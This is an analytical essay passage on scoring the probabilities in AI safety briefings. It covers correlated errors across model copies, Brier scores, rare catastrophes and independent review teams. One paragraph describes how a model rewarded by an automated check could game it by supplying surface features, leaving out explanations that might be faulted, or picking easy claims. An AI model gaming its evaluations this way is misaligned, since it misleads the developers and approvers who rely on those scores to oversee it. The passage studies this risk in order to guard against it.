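A developer might use a single model to write all its safety briefings, which would make the wording more consistent and some errors easier to correct. A person may make a few dozen forecasts a year, while a model could answer thousands of questions whose outcomes soon become known. If those answers showed that the model was consistently underconfident, the developer could adjust the model's figures, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The developer would need a new record of answers and outcomes whenever it replaced the model.

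However, the same mistake could appear in every briefing. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of overlooking a flaw in an argument. All three will overlook it only 0.8% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model, all three may overlook it nearly 20% of the time, and the approver will see three reports that agree.

Using AI to write briefings might also narrow the range of views in them. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that writing with AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretations. In 1951, Sherman Kent asked his colleagues for the odds of an invasion of Yugoslavia and learned that they disagreed. A developer that relied on one model could not discover disagreement this way.

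Training could make matters worse. If a developer rewarded the model for passing an automated check against ICD 203, the model would learn some useful habits, such as using the right terms. But raters in the 2019 experiment complained that the official scale gave too much credit for headings and for separating information in an obvious way. A model could learn to supply those features without reasoning any better. It might also learn to leave out explanations that a checker could fault. The developer could then mistake a higher pass rate for better analysis.

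Rewarding the model for a good Brier score would be better, because honest probabilities earn the best expected score. But a model that could choose its own claims might learn to choose easy ones, so the developer would have to set the questions. The developer should also keep some tests out of training and have people read a sample of the briefings alongside the evidence for them.

### Disasters too rare to score

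Checking a stated probability depends on outcomes, and the most important claims in a safety briefing may never produce one. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% for each release when the true chance is 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in 50 releases is about 60%, compared with about 95% if the developer were right. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the lower figure was correct.

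The error also barely changes the Brier score. If the true chance is 1%, writing 0.1% worsens the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.00998, a change of less than 1%.

Tetlock and Mellers raise a related objection, that the score penalizes predicting too much and predicting too little equally. Forecasters who were wrong only once, but failed to predict a third world war, could rank first. Counting missed disasters more heavily would address this, but forecasters could then improve their expected scores by overstating the chance of disaster. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster gets the best expected score by writing 53%. It is better for forecasters to report the probabilities they believe and for the approver to take severity into account.

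The fact that an event didn't happen can also be misleading. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a forecast about a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If the deadline passes without one, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability gets the best score, even if the two countries were so close to fighting that one nervous junior officer could have started it. A forecaster who gave a higher probability may have understood the situation better.

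Scoring claims that will be settled sooner partly addresses this problem. Before release, evaluators could give a probability that an outside team will get past a safeguard within two weeks, or that another month of testing will raise their estimate of some danger above 10%. They could also forecast the number of near misses in the first three months after release. If these forecasts are often wrong, an approver has good reason to doubt the same evaluators' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

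Success at predicting next month's test results would not show that evaluators can predict how a model will behave after years of use. In earlier research, Tetlock found that political experts did worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more.

Another partial remedy is to have a second team estimate the risk from the same evidence without seeing the first team's figure or wording. If one team estimates 0.1% and the other 3%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the approver can find out why before anything has happened. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both teams may have relied on the same flawed test. If the second team were another copy of the model that wrote the briefing, its agreement would add very little evidence.
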